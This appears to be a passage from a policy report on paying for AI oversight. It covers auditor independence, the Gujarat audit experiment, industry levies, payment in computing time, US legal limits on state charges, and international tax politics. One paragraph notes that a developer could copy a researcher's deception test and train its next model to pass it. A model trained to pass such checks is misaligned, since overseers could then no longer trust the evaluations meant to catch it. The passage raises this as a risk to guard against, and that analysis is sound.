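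Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may hold a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the audit's results. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on the premises and may restrict note-taking. The text does not stop a developer from replacing an auditor whose report it disliked.

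The same text charges large developers a pro rata share of the state's cost of administering the law, as New York does. Illinois would therefore divide its own administrative costs among developers but leave each developer to make a private deal with its auditor. Adding the auditors' fees to the shared costs would be a fairly small change to the law.

California passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026, and neither requires developers to commission an audit. Under the first, described in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state will designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". They may charge the companies they assess reasonable market rates, regardless of the result. The state can withdraw the designation over a conflict of interest. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, stresses that the scheme is voluntary.

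Fathom, an organisation that promotes private oversight of AI, sponsored the bill, and several technology trade associations opposed it, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), written while Ball was a fellow at Fathom, had proposed a stronger version. In that version, government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers, and developers that joined would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Under California's law, an audit counts as evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the outcome. Ball wants the private bodies to compete, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. Those safeguards would matter a great deal, because auditors competing for paying clients have a reason to please them.

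According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California's second law allows only registered auditors to offer audits of compliance with state AI law from 2029. They may not seek or accept a job with a client while working on its audit. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, which would have done more to discourage auditors from being lenient with a future employer.

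Auditors will pay registration fees towards the cost of the scheme. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) put that cost at $5–10 million a year for an earlier version of the bill. If 20 auditors registered and their fees covered all of it, each would owe $250,000–500,000 a year. A small non-profit evaluator might not be able to afford that, so the state should charge developers for most of the cost.

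### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the two-year study, which was run with the state's pollution regulator and covered 473 industrial plants. Since 1996, such plants had hired and paid their own auditors, who measured their air and water pollution and sent a report to the regulator. A bad report could lead to a fine or closure.

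In a draft of the same study, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012) estimated that a thorough audit of a textile factory cost around 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying about 24,000 on average. The low prices were an early sign that some auditors were probably reporting measurements they had never taken.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system with four parts:

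1. *Assignment.* Each plant had to accept an auditor that the researchers had picked at random.
2. *Central payment.* Auditors received a flat fee from a common pool, set at 45,000 rupees in the first year.
3. *Rechecks.* An independent technical team made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. *Accuracy pay.* In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

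Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely showed a reading within the legal limit. The new system cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures the normal spread of readings). The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the fall, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

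The experiment tested the four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues do have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. 3ie (2019), which supported the study, reports that the regulator approved random assignment, preset fees and rechecks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also credits the experiment with prompting the reform.

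### Why a false report can be the cheaper one

The 2012 draft by Duflo and colleagues includes a simple model of the old system. An auditor that files a false report may win more business, because other firms hear that it is lenient. It also risks losing its licence and all its future business. The extra fee it needs for a false report is:

(chance of being caught × value of future business) − value of a reputation for leniency

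Suppose an AI auditor would lose $50 million in future business if it were caught filing a false report, but would gain $3 million from a reputation for leniency. With a 2% chance of being caught, its expected loss is $1 million, which is $2 million less than the gain, so it would charge the developer $2 million less for a false report than for a true one. If rechecks raise the chance to 20%, the expected loss rises to $10 million, and a false report would cost the developer $7 million more than a true one.

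An honest report still doesn't guarantee that the developer fixes the problem. In the model, a firm chooses the cheapest of three options: fixing the problem, paying for a false report, or accepting an honest report and paying the fine. The Illinois bill limits the penalty for a first violation to $1 million. If a repair costs $5 million and a false report $7 million, paying the fine is the developer's best option, unless it also fears damage to its reputation. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, so its auditors' reports could have much more serious consequences.

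### Applying the results to five developers

Random assignment works less well when there are few auditors to choose from. In the second year of the Gujarat experiment, 34 auditors took part across the two systems, but an AI office might find only four organisations able to examine a frontier model. If one has recently worked for the developer and another lacks the right expertise, the developer can guess that it will get one of the remaining two.

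Central payment and rechecks don't need a large pool of auditors, and central payment may matter more for AI than it did in Gujarat. An audit team there could handle up to 15 plants a year, so a team at that limit would lose about 7% of its work if one client left. An AI evaluator with five equal clients would lose 20% of its income. The office could assign each developer an evaluator for three years, pay the evaluator from the levy, and then assign a different one. It would still need to restrict consulting contracts and job offers from developers to evaluators, because developers could use them to reward favorable reports.

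Rechecks could be easier for AI models than for chimney smoke in one respect, because a developer can preserve a version of its model for a second team to test in the same way, whereas the smoke is gone by the time that team arrives. But competent auditors can disagree on many questions, such as whether a company's internal controls are adequate, and a bonus for accuracy might then encourage the first auditor to guess what the second will think. The bonus should therefore apply only to tests whose results another team can reproduce.

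The cost would be modest. If five audits cost $5 million each and rechecks added 20%, the total would be $30 million a year, or about 0.03% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue.

The United States already uses a levy to fund inspections of financial auditors. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The board had a budget of roughly $400 million in 2025, most of it from a fee on public companies and brokers. A public company's share of the fee depends on its market value, and the smallest companies owe nothing. Because the audit firms pay only minor fees, they have little financial influence over their inspectors.

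However, each company still hires and pays its own auditor. The PCAOB system therefore has Gujarat's rechecks but not its random assignment of auditors or central payment. In 2023 PCAOB inspectors found serious gaps in the evidence behind 46% of the audits they examined, although they deliberately look at riskier ones. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, supported making companies change auditors regularly, but the reform did not pass.

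A separate fee gives the board limited political protection. The SEC appoints its members and approves its annual budget. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and given its work to the SEC. Only the Senate's reconciliation rules kept that provision out of the final bill. An AI auditing office would need fixed terms for its leaders as well as its own income.

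### Research money from Britain's gambling levy

Britain recently replaced the gambling industry's voluntary contributions with a levy. The gambling regulator used to require operators to contribute to research, education or treatment, but it did not set the amount, and some gave as little as £1. The UK government's *Gambling Levy Regulations 2025* (2025) introduced fixed rates from 6 April 2025. Most operators pay the levy on their gross gambling yield, roughly what customers stake minus what they win.

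| Activity | Rate on the previous year's yield |
|---|---|
| Online gambling and gambling software | 1.1% |
| Casinos and betting shops | 0.5% |
| Racecourse bookmakers, bingo halls and adult gaming centres | 0.2% |
| Family arcades, pool betting and gaming-machine suppliers | 0.1% |

Under the UK's gambling levy, an online operator with a yield of £500 million owes £5.5 million, while a chain of betting shops with the same yield owes £2.5 million. The UK government's *Statutory gambling levy* reports that the levy raised just under £120 million in its first year. Half goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research, so research gets about £24 million.

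Gambling companies no longer choose who receives the money. They pay it to the regulator, and public bodies spend it. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which brings together Britain's research councils, controls most of the research share. By law, ministers are supposed to let experts choose between individual research proposals. UKRI first invited proposals for a centre to coordinate research on gambling harms, a set of research partnerships and quick reviews of existing evidence. The regulator gets a small share for research relevant to its own rules.

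It is too early to tell whether the levy has improved the research, but two problems have already appeared. SBC News (2025), which covers the betting industry, pointed out that ministers were dissolving NHS England after putting it in charge of treatment. The change of system also put existing services at risk. The UK government's *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* made it a priority to protect treatment and support during the transition. An AI levy could cause similar trouble if donors stopped supporting independent safety groups as soon as the law passed, but the first public grants arrived a year later.

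A council for AI research would also struggle to find reviewers without ties to the industry. Many leading experts have worked for a developer or taken money from one, and excluding them all would leave few people able to judge a technical proposal. The council could publish reviewers' interests and let them review only projects that don't affect their former employers.

AI companies' own funds are much smaller. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, launched its AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with a little over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors. Britain's gambling levy provides about three times as much for research each year. An outside non-profit, the Meridian Institute, initially ran the fund, with an advisory committee that included company experts. The Forum took over after the institute closed in 2025, which brought the fund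 closer to the companies whose models it pays researchers to study.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a public body, leads the Alignment Project, which started in July 2025 with about £15 million from governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. Public leadership is an improvement on an industry-run fund, but the companies can still decide whether to give again, whereas a levy would require them to pay.

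Developers could pay the full levy and still refuse to let outside researchers study how their most capable models work internally. A law that funds independent research therefore needs to give approved projects a separate right of access to those models.

### Cash or computing time?

Developers could also pay part of a levy in computing time. The National AI Research Resource pilot, which began in January 2024, relied partly on donated computing. Microsoft promised $20 million in computing credits, and Nvidia $30 million in computing and software. Compulsory contributions would need stricter terms, because companies will look for the cheapest way to make them.

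The first difficulty with letting developers pay in computing time is valuing it. Suppose a developer owes $100 million and its list price is $4 per chip-hour. It could settle the bill with 25 million chip-hours, but if a large buyer could negotiate a price of $3, the same sum in cash would buy about 33 million. Providing the 25 million hours might cost the developer only $2 each, or $50 million in total, and less if its chips would otherwise have been idle. Lawmakers should specify the number of hours, the type of chip and how long a job may run without interruption, and update these terms as hardware improves.

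Payment in kind is most useful when chips are scarce. A public programme with cash may have to wait behind much larger customers, while a developer can reassign machines that are already running. This advantage is weaker for developers that rent their computers. Anthropic, for example, would have to pass on computing time it buys from Amazon or Google, and the government could rent from those companies directly.

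The research council should decide who gets the time. If developers chose, they could favour researchers who study harmless subjects or who hope to work for them. Many companies' terms of use also forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which some safety researchers need to do. The law should protect approved projects from being cut off for breaking those terms.

Confidentiality is harder to guarantee. The company that runs the computers can see when a job starts and how much power it uses, and may be able to see the program and data too. If a researcher builds a test for deception on a developer's machines, the developer could copy the test and train its next model to pass it. Encryption and specially protected chips would reduce the risk. Moving the work to a rival's computers would keep the test from the developer, but might expose details of the developer's model to the rival.

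Researchers would also depend on a company they may criticise. A developer could cite a technical fault or a security concern to suspend a project just before publication. Switching suppliers takes time, especially if the researchers wrote their software for Google's chips and only Nvidia's are available. The council could keep enough cash in reserve to rent three months of computing from another supplier.

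For most research, cash is better than computing time because the council can compare suppliers and change them. The main exception is research on the internals of a developer's model, since the developer may refuse to let a copy leave its computers. The law could then require the developer to supply access and computing time, and credit the time against its levy at the price the council pays elsewhere.

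## Can one state or country collect the levy alone?

A government can charge any company that sells to its residents, even one with no local office. If it acts alone, the taxed activity may move away, a court may strike down the levy, or another government may retaliate. These risks depend on where the levy applies.

### Four places to charge

| Place | Who can collect | What can move | How the levy reaches foreign developers |
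|---|---|---|---|
| Where the developer trains the model | The host of the training run | The next training run | Only if they train there |
| Where data centres stand | The host of the data centre | New buildings, and work sent to existing ones | Through the operator or its electricity bill |
| Where the company has its seat | The home government | The seat, with difficulty | It doesn't |
| Where customers are | The customers' government | Very little | Through registration, or through the customer |

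Training is probably the easiest activity to move, because its product is a file. A developer can train a model in one country, copy it to another and choose a new site for the next model. Data centres stay where they are, but companies can move computing work from one to another. Irwin and colleagues warn that companies facing higher corporate or automation taxes may run their models in low-tax countries.

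A home government can charge a company on its worldwide sales, which gives the United States by far the largest base. Leaving the country to avoid the levy can be hard, because American tax law often still treats a company as American if its old shareholders own at least 80% of the new foreign parent. Moving from one state to another is much easier.

Customers are the hardest to move. Irwin and colleagues prefer to charge the levy where people use AI, partly because countries without their own developers would then get some of the revenue. The European Union already collects value-added tax (VAT) this way. Foreign sellers of digital services must register and charge VAT to consumers, while business customers account for the tax themselves. An AI levy could use both methods. A multinational customer might sign its contract through an affiliate in a country with no levy, so the levy should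 depend on where the users are as well as on the billing address.

Suppose an American developer spends $2 billion training a model in Canada and $1 billion a year running it in Ireland, and sells customers in Germany $4 billion of access a year. All four countries charge a 0.1% levy.

| Country | What it charges | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Training spending | $2 million, once |
| Ireland | Spending on running the model | $1 million a year |
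| United States | Worldwide revenue | $4 million a year |
| Germany | Sales to German customers | $4 million a year |

The developer owes $11 million in the first year, or 0.275% of its revenue. Germany and the United States are both charging a levy on the same sales, so one of them would need to credit what the other collects.

If training in Norway would cost $10 million more than in Canada, a $2 million Canadian levy gives the developer no reason to leave. At 3%, the Canadian levy would be $60 million, and the developer would train its next model in Norway. A 3% German levy on sales would cost the developer $120 million a year, but avoiding it would mean giving up $4 billion of sales. However, a sales levy would raise nothing if the developer used the model only inside the company, while Canada could still charge for the training run.

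Nobody seems to have measured whether AI training or data centres move in response to a levy. The closest evidence Irwin and colleagues cite is a 2016 study by Ufuk Akcigit, Salomé Baslandze and Stefanie Stantcheva, which found that top income tax rates influence where the most successful inventors live. When the share of income these inventors could keep rose by 1%, the number of foreign ones in a country rose by about 1%, but the number of domestic ones hardly changed. Because the study covers people and their own income taxes, it is weak evidence of whether a company would move a data centre to avoid a levy of 0.1% of its costs.

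### What limits an American state

Most of the legal limits restrict states more than Congress. They also depend on whether a court considers the levy a tax or a regulatory fee, whatever the legislature calls it.

A widely used test for telling a tax from a fee comes from a 1992 opinion by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge. In the classic cases, a legislature imposes a tax on many people to pay for things that benefit the whole community, while an agency imposes a regulatory fee on those it regulates to cover its costs. A levy with few payers therefore looks more like a fee. In the 1992 case, Puerto Rico had charged a single telephone company 3% of its gross revenue, and the court called the charge a fee because the money paid for regulation.

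New York's charge fits the description of a fee well, since developers pay only the cost of administering the law that covers them. Adding research grants or a public computing cluster would make it look more like a tax. The distinction matters in California, where a tax needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. The state constitution exempts charges for the reasonable cost of inspections and audits from that rule, but probably not charges for general safety research. Calling a levy a fee also has a drawback, because the federal law that usually stops federal courts from blocking the collection of state taxes doesn't protect fees.

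The Internet Tax Freedom Act, which Congress passed in 1998 and made permanent in 2016, bars states from taxing internet access or imposing discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce. A tax is discriminatory if the state doesn't also charge it on similar things sold offline. In August 2026 the Maryland Tax Court used the Act to strike down the state's tax on digital advertising, according to Business Standard's *US tax court strikes down digital ad tax*. The court saw little difference between digital ads and print or billboard ads, which Maryland didn't tax. It ordered refunds to Apple, Google and Peacock TV. The state's legislative leaders expect the case to continue.

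A state token tax would face the same question. If a customer can buy a translation from a chatbot or a person, a developer could argue that taxing only the chatbot is discriminatory. The Act's definition of a tax excludes fees for a "specific privilege, service, or benefit". New York bars large developers from operating a frontier model unless they pay their share, so it could argue that the payment buys a privilege, though a court might disagree. Virginia's tax on data-centre electricity is safer because it falls on power, not on online sales.

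The Constitution also limits how states tax interstate business. Since a 1977 Supreme Court decision, these taxes have had to meet four conditions: a real connection between the state and the activity, a fair division among states, no discrimination against interstate trade, and a reasonable relation to what the state provides. Since 2018, sales alone can establish that connection, so a developer doesn't need an office in a state to be taxed there.

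Fair division was one of the problems with Maryland's advertising tax. The state taxed only advertising revenue earned in Maryland, but the rate depended on a company's worldwide revenue, rising from 2.5% for companies above $100 million to 10% for those at $15 billion or more. A company with $10 million of Maryland advertising revenue would owe $250,000 if its worldwide revenue was just over $100 million, but $1 million if it was $15 billion. The tax court objected to this use of worldwide revenue.

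Maryland's ruling doesn't bind New York, but New York should consider it when deciding how to divide its costs. Suppose two developers each have worldwide revenue of $10 billion, but one sells $1 billion of access in New York and the other $10 million. If New York divided the $10.4 million budget in proportion to worldwide revenue, each would owe $5.2 million. If it used New York sales instead, the first would owe about $10.3 million and the second about $100,000. New York could argue that a dangerous model needs the same supervision however few New Yorkers buy it, but state sales would be the safer basis in court.

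### Charging a few firms by name

A law that lists the payers by name could also be challenged as a bill of attainder, a law that punishes particular people without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. In 2002 a federal appeals court applied this ban to protect a company, Consolidated Edison, after New York barred it from charging its customers for the costs of a power-station shutdown. A modest fee for supervision is hard to describe as punishment, particularly if any company that later crosses a threshold would also owe it. A law that named OpenAI and Anthropic and accused them of recklessness would be much more vulnerable to this challenge.

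Free speech is a less obvious problem. Minnesota once taxed the ink and paper that newspapers used, but exempted the first $100,000 worth. Only 11 publishers owed anything in 1974, and one of them paid about two-thirds of the total. The Supreme Court struck the tax down in 1983, partly because it singled out a few members of the press. The courts haven't settled how far the output of an AI model counts as speech, but the Maryland court found that the advertising tax violated the First Amendment. In 2025, a federal court separately ruled against the part of Maryland's law that stopped companies from telling customers about the tax. An AI levy should let developers show the charge on their invoices.

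### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress can end even a lawful state charge by passing a federal law that overrides, or preempts, the state law behind it. Congress has refused to do this several times. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to use the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In March 2026 the White House and House Republican leaders were trying to add preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

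President Trump also acted without Congress. His December 2025 executive order told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers New York's and California's laws prime targets. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected to the administration's preemption efforts. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, but this one also directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with AI laws it considers onerous. The government had allocated New York about $665 million of that money, roughly 64 times the state's budget for overseeing AI, so losing even a small part would cost the state more than the charge brings in.

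Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would block, for three years, state laws on how developers build AI models, but states could still regulate how AI is used. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of New York, California and Illinois would be "federalized". The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which was still waiting for a committee hearing in September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

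The election has since changed the bill's direction. Lau and colleagues, writing on 1 December, cite a Politico report that Trahan is reworking it to preempt only state laws less strict than the federal one, and may go ahead without Obernolte. No preemption law had passed by then, and the bill will lapse in early January unless Congress acts. New York's Act is therefore likely to take effect before Congress decides.

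Preemption would threaten New York's charge more than Virginia's tax. If federal law removed developers' duties under New York's Act, the state would soon have no costs to recover. Virginia's tax doesn't regulate how anyone builds a model. Under Trahan's newer approach, much would depend on how a court compares the federal and state laws. New York is stricter on reporting serious incidents, which it requires within 72 hours, while the June draft allows 15 days for most of them. But the draft is stricter on audits, since it requires two outside audits a year and New York requires none. If a court compared the laws rule by rule, New York's reporting duty might remain in place, along with the charge that pays for it.

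### Digital services taxes and American retaliation

Countries outside the United States face a political obstacle more than a legal one. Most frontier developers are American, so the US government would see a levy on them as similar to the digital services taxes it has fought since 2019. In 2021 American trade officials concluded that the taxes in Austria, Spain and Britain discriminated against American companies. That June they announced 25% tariffs on goods from those three countries and from India, Italy and Turkey, but postponed them for 180 days while talks continued, according to One News Page's *U.S. Imposes Tariffs on Six Countries Over Digital Taxes*. The tariffs never took effect.

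The pressure has grown since then. India ended its 6% levy on online advertising in April 2025. Canada dropped its 3% digital tax that June, two days after Trump broke off trade talks and a day before the first payments were due. A year later Trump threatened a 100% tariff on any country that taxes American technology companies this way. Stan (2026), in *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*, reported that the threat came a day after the EU had ratified its trade deal with the United States, and that Brussels refused to give in. Britain's government, by contrast, signalled in August that it might reconsider its tax, according to Ventura (2026), in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*.

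The EU is nevertheless discussing a common tax again. In November António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, proposed a 3% charge on online advertising, digital marketplaces and the sale of user data. It would apply to companies with worldwide revenue above €750 million and relevant EU revenue of at least €50 million. TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech* reports that France, Italy, Spain and Denmark support a digital tax, while Ireland, Sweden, Malta and the Netherlands are reluctant. New EU taxes need every member state's agreement, which a similar plan failed to get in 2018. The leaders meet again on 17 and 18 December.

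Townhall's *Brussels’ Spending Ambitions Are No Excuse to Tax American Innovation* (2026), an opinion article against the plan, argues that high revenue thresholds expose American companies while sparing smaller European competitors that offer similar services. This describes the effect fairly but doesn't prove that the thresholds are a pretext for targeting American companies, because they also spare small American companies, and a tax office gains little from taxing small companies. Even without a pretext, Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the American government respond to foreign practices that are "unjustifiable, unreasonable or discriminatory" and burden American commerce, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *USTR Proposes New Tariffs Following Section 301 Investigations Into Manufacturing Overcapacity* (2026) explains.

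Tariffs under Section 301 take a long time to impose. They require an investigation, a finding, public comments and a hearing, according to Hunton's *USTR’s New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* (2026). Recent investigations into industrial overcapacity opened on 11 March, produced findings on 25 November and will reach hearings only in late January 2027. An "immediate" 100% tariff would therefore probably need a legal basis other than Section 301, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers. But Canada gave way within two days without any tariff, because it wanted the talks to resume.

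A European levy with New York's thresholds would fall mainly on American companies and might leave out Mistral, the leading French developer. Its defenders could argue that an American state charges the same companies, which defenders of digital services taxes cannot. A country that copied New York's thresholds, charged its own developers on the same terms and collected only the cost of supervision could defend its levy much more easily than one charging 3% for its general budget. The EU's existing fee for supervising large online platforms follows that approach.

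The rate would still be a problem for a medium-sized country. If British customers account for 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue of $110 billion, a 0.1% levy on British sales would raise $5.5 million. Fully funding Britain's AI Security Institute, which costs about $75 million a year, would require a 1.4% levy. That is not far below the 2% digital services tax that Trump wants Britain to drop. Britain has a lot at stake in a trade dispute with the United States, to which it exported about £59 billion of goods in 2024. A British minister could reasonably fund the institute from general taxation to avoid one.

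Governments could also rely on VAT, which about 170 countries already have. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation told Bloomberg Government that extending it to digital services not yet covered would be better than a new AI tax. VAT treats foreign and domestic sellers alike, so it is hard to attack as discriminatory. But businesses usually reclaim the VAT they pay, so consumers bear the tax, and the revenue normally goes to the general budget.

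### Acting together, or starting alone

Ben Ansell's *Taxing times*, an Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR) paper on British taxes, predicts that a token tax would depend on international cooperation because it would require consistent audits of AI companies. The paper gives two reasons for coordination, both quoted in The National: British service companies that use AI would pay a tax that their foreign rivals avoid, and Britain would have to ask companies based in the United States and China to accept continuous auditing for the benefit of the British treasury.

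Both reasons are persuasive for a large token tax but weak for a small levy on sales. A British law firm that spends £10 million a year on AI would pay up to £1 million more under a 10% tax, enough to matter when it competes with a firm in New York. At 0.1% it would pay £10,000. A levy on British sales also wouldn't need token audits, because the tax office could check invoices against business customers' own accounts. A country can therefore start alone with a levy on sales to customers within its borders, if the rate is low and it is willing to face American objections.

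Irwin and colleagues suggest regional "coalitions of the willing" because a large market is harder to threaten than one country, much as trade unions are stronger when they bargain together. The EU is the obvious candidate, but its unanimity rule gives Ireland a veto over a tax. EU law lets nine or more members go ahead without the others, but a group that began trying this in 2013 with a financial transaction tax never agreed on one. A supervisory fee could be easier to adopt, since the EU introduced its platform fee through a regulation that needed only a qualified majority of member states.

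A shared minimum rate would be most useful for levies on training or data centres, where countries might undercut each other. Nobody seems to have proposed one for AI in detail, but the 15% minimum tax on multinational companies' profits, which more than 130 countries agreed on in 2021, shows how it might work. Suppose the members of an agreement set a minimum of 0.1% on training costs, and a country outside the agreement charges 0.04%. If a developer does a $2 billion training run in that country, the country collects $800,000 and the members where the model is on sale collect the other $1.2 million, so the developer gains nothing from the lower rate.

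The United States is the weak point. In January 2026 the countries in the profit-tax agreement largely exempted groups with American parent companies. In *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious*, written for the campaign group Tax Justice UK, Lacey (2026) treats American efforts to weaken the agreement as a reason for Britain to keep its digital services tax. If the United States also stayed out of an AI agreement, the members would have to collect the difference from American developers through sales in their own markets, and Washington would probably object, as it does to digital taxes.

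Countries could pool the spending without agreeing on a common levy, because each could raise its contribution from a levy, general taxation or both. Like the developers, each country is tempted to let the others pay for shared research, but an agreed formula for contributions reduces that temptation. CERN, the European physics laboratory, divides its costs among its members roughly in proportion to national income. If governments created a $125 million research fund and divided the cost by their customers' share of AI spending, Britain would pay about $6.3 million if its share were 5%. If American customers accounted for half of the spending and the United States refused to join, Britain's payment would double to $12.5 million, which is still a tenth of the cost of running the same programme alone.
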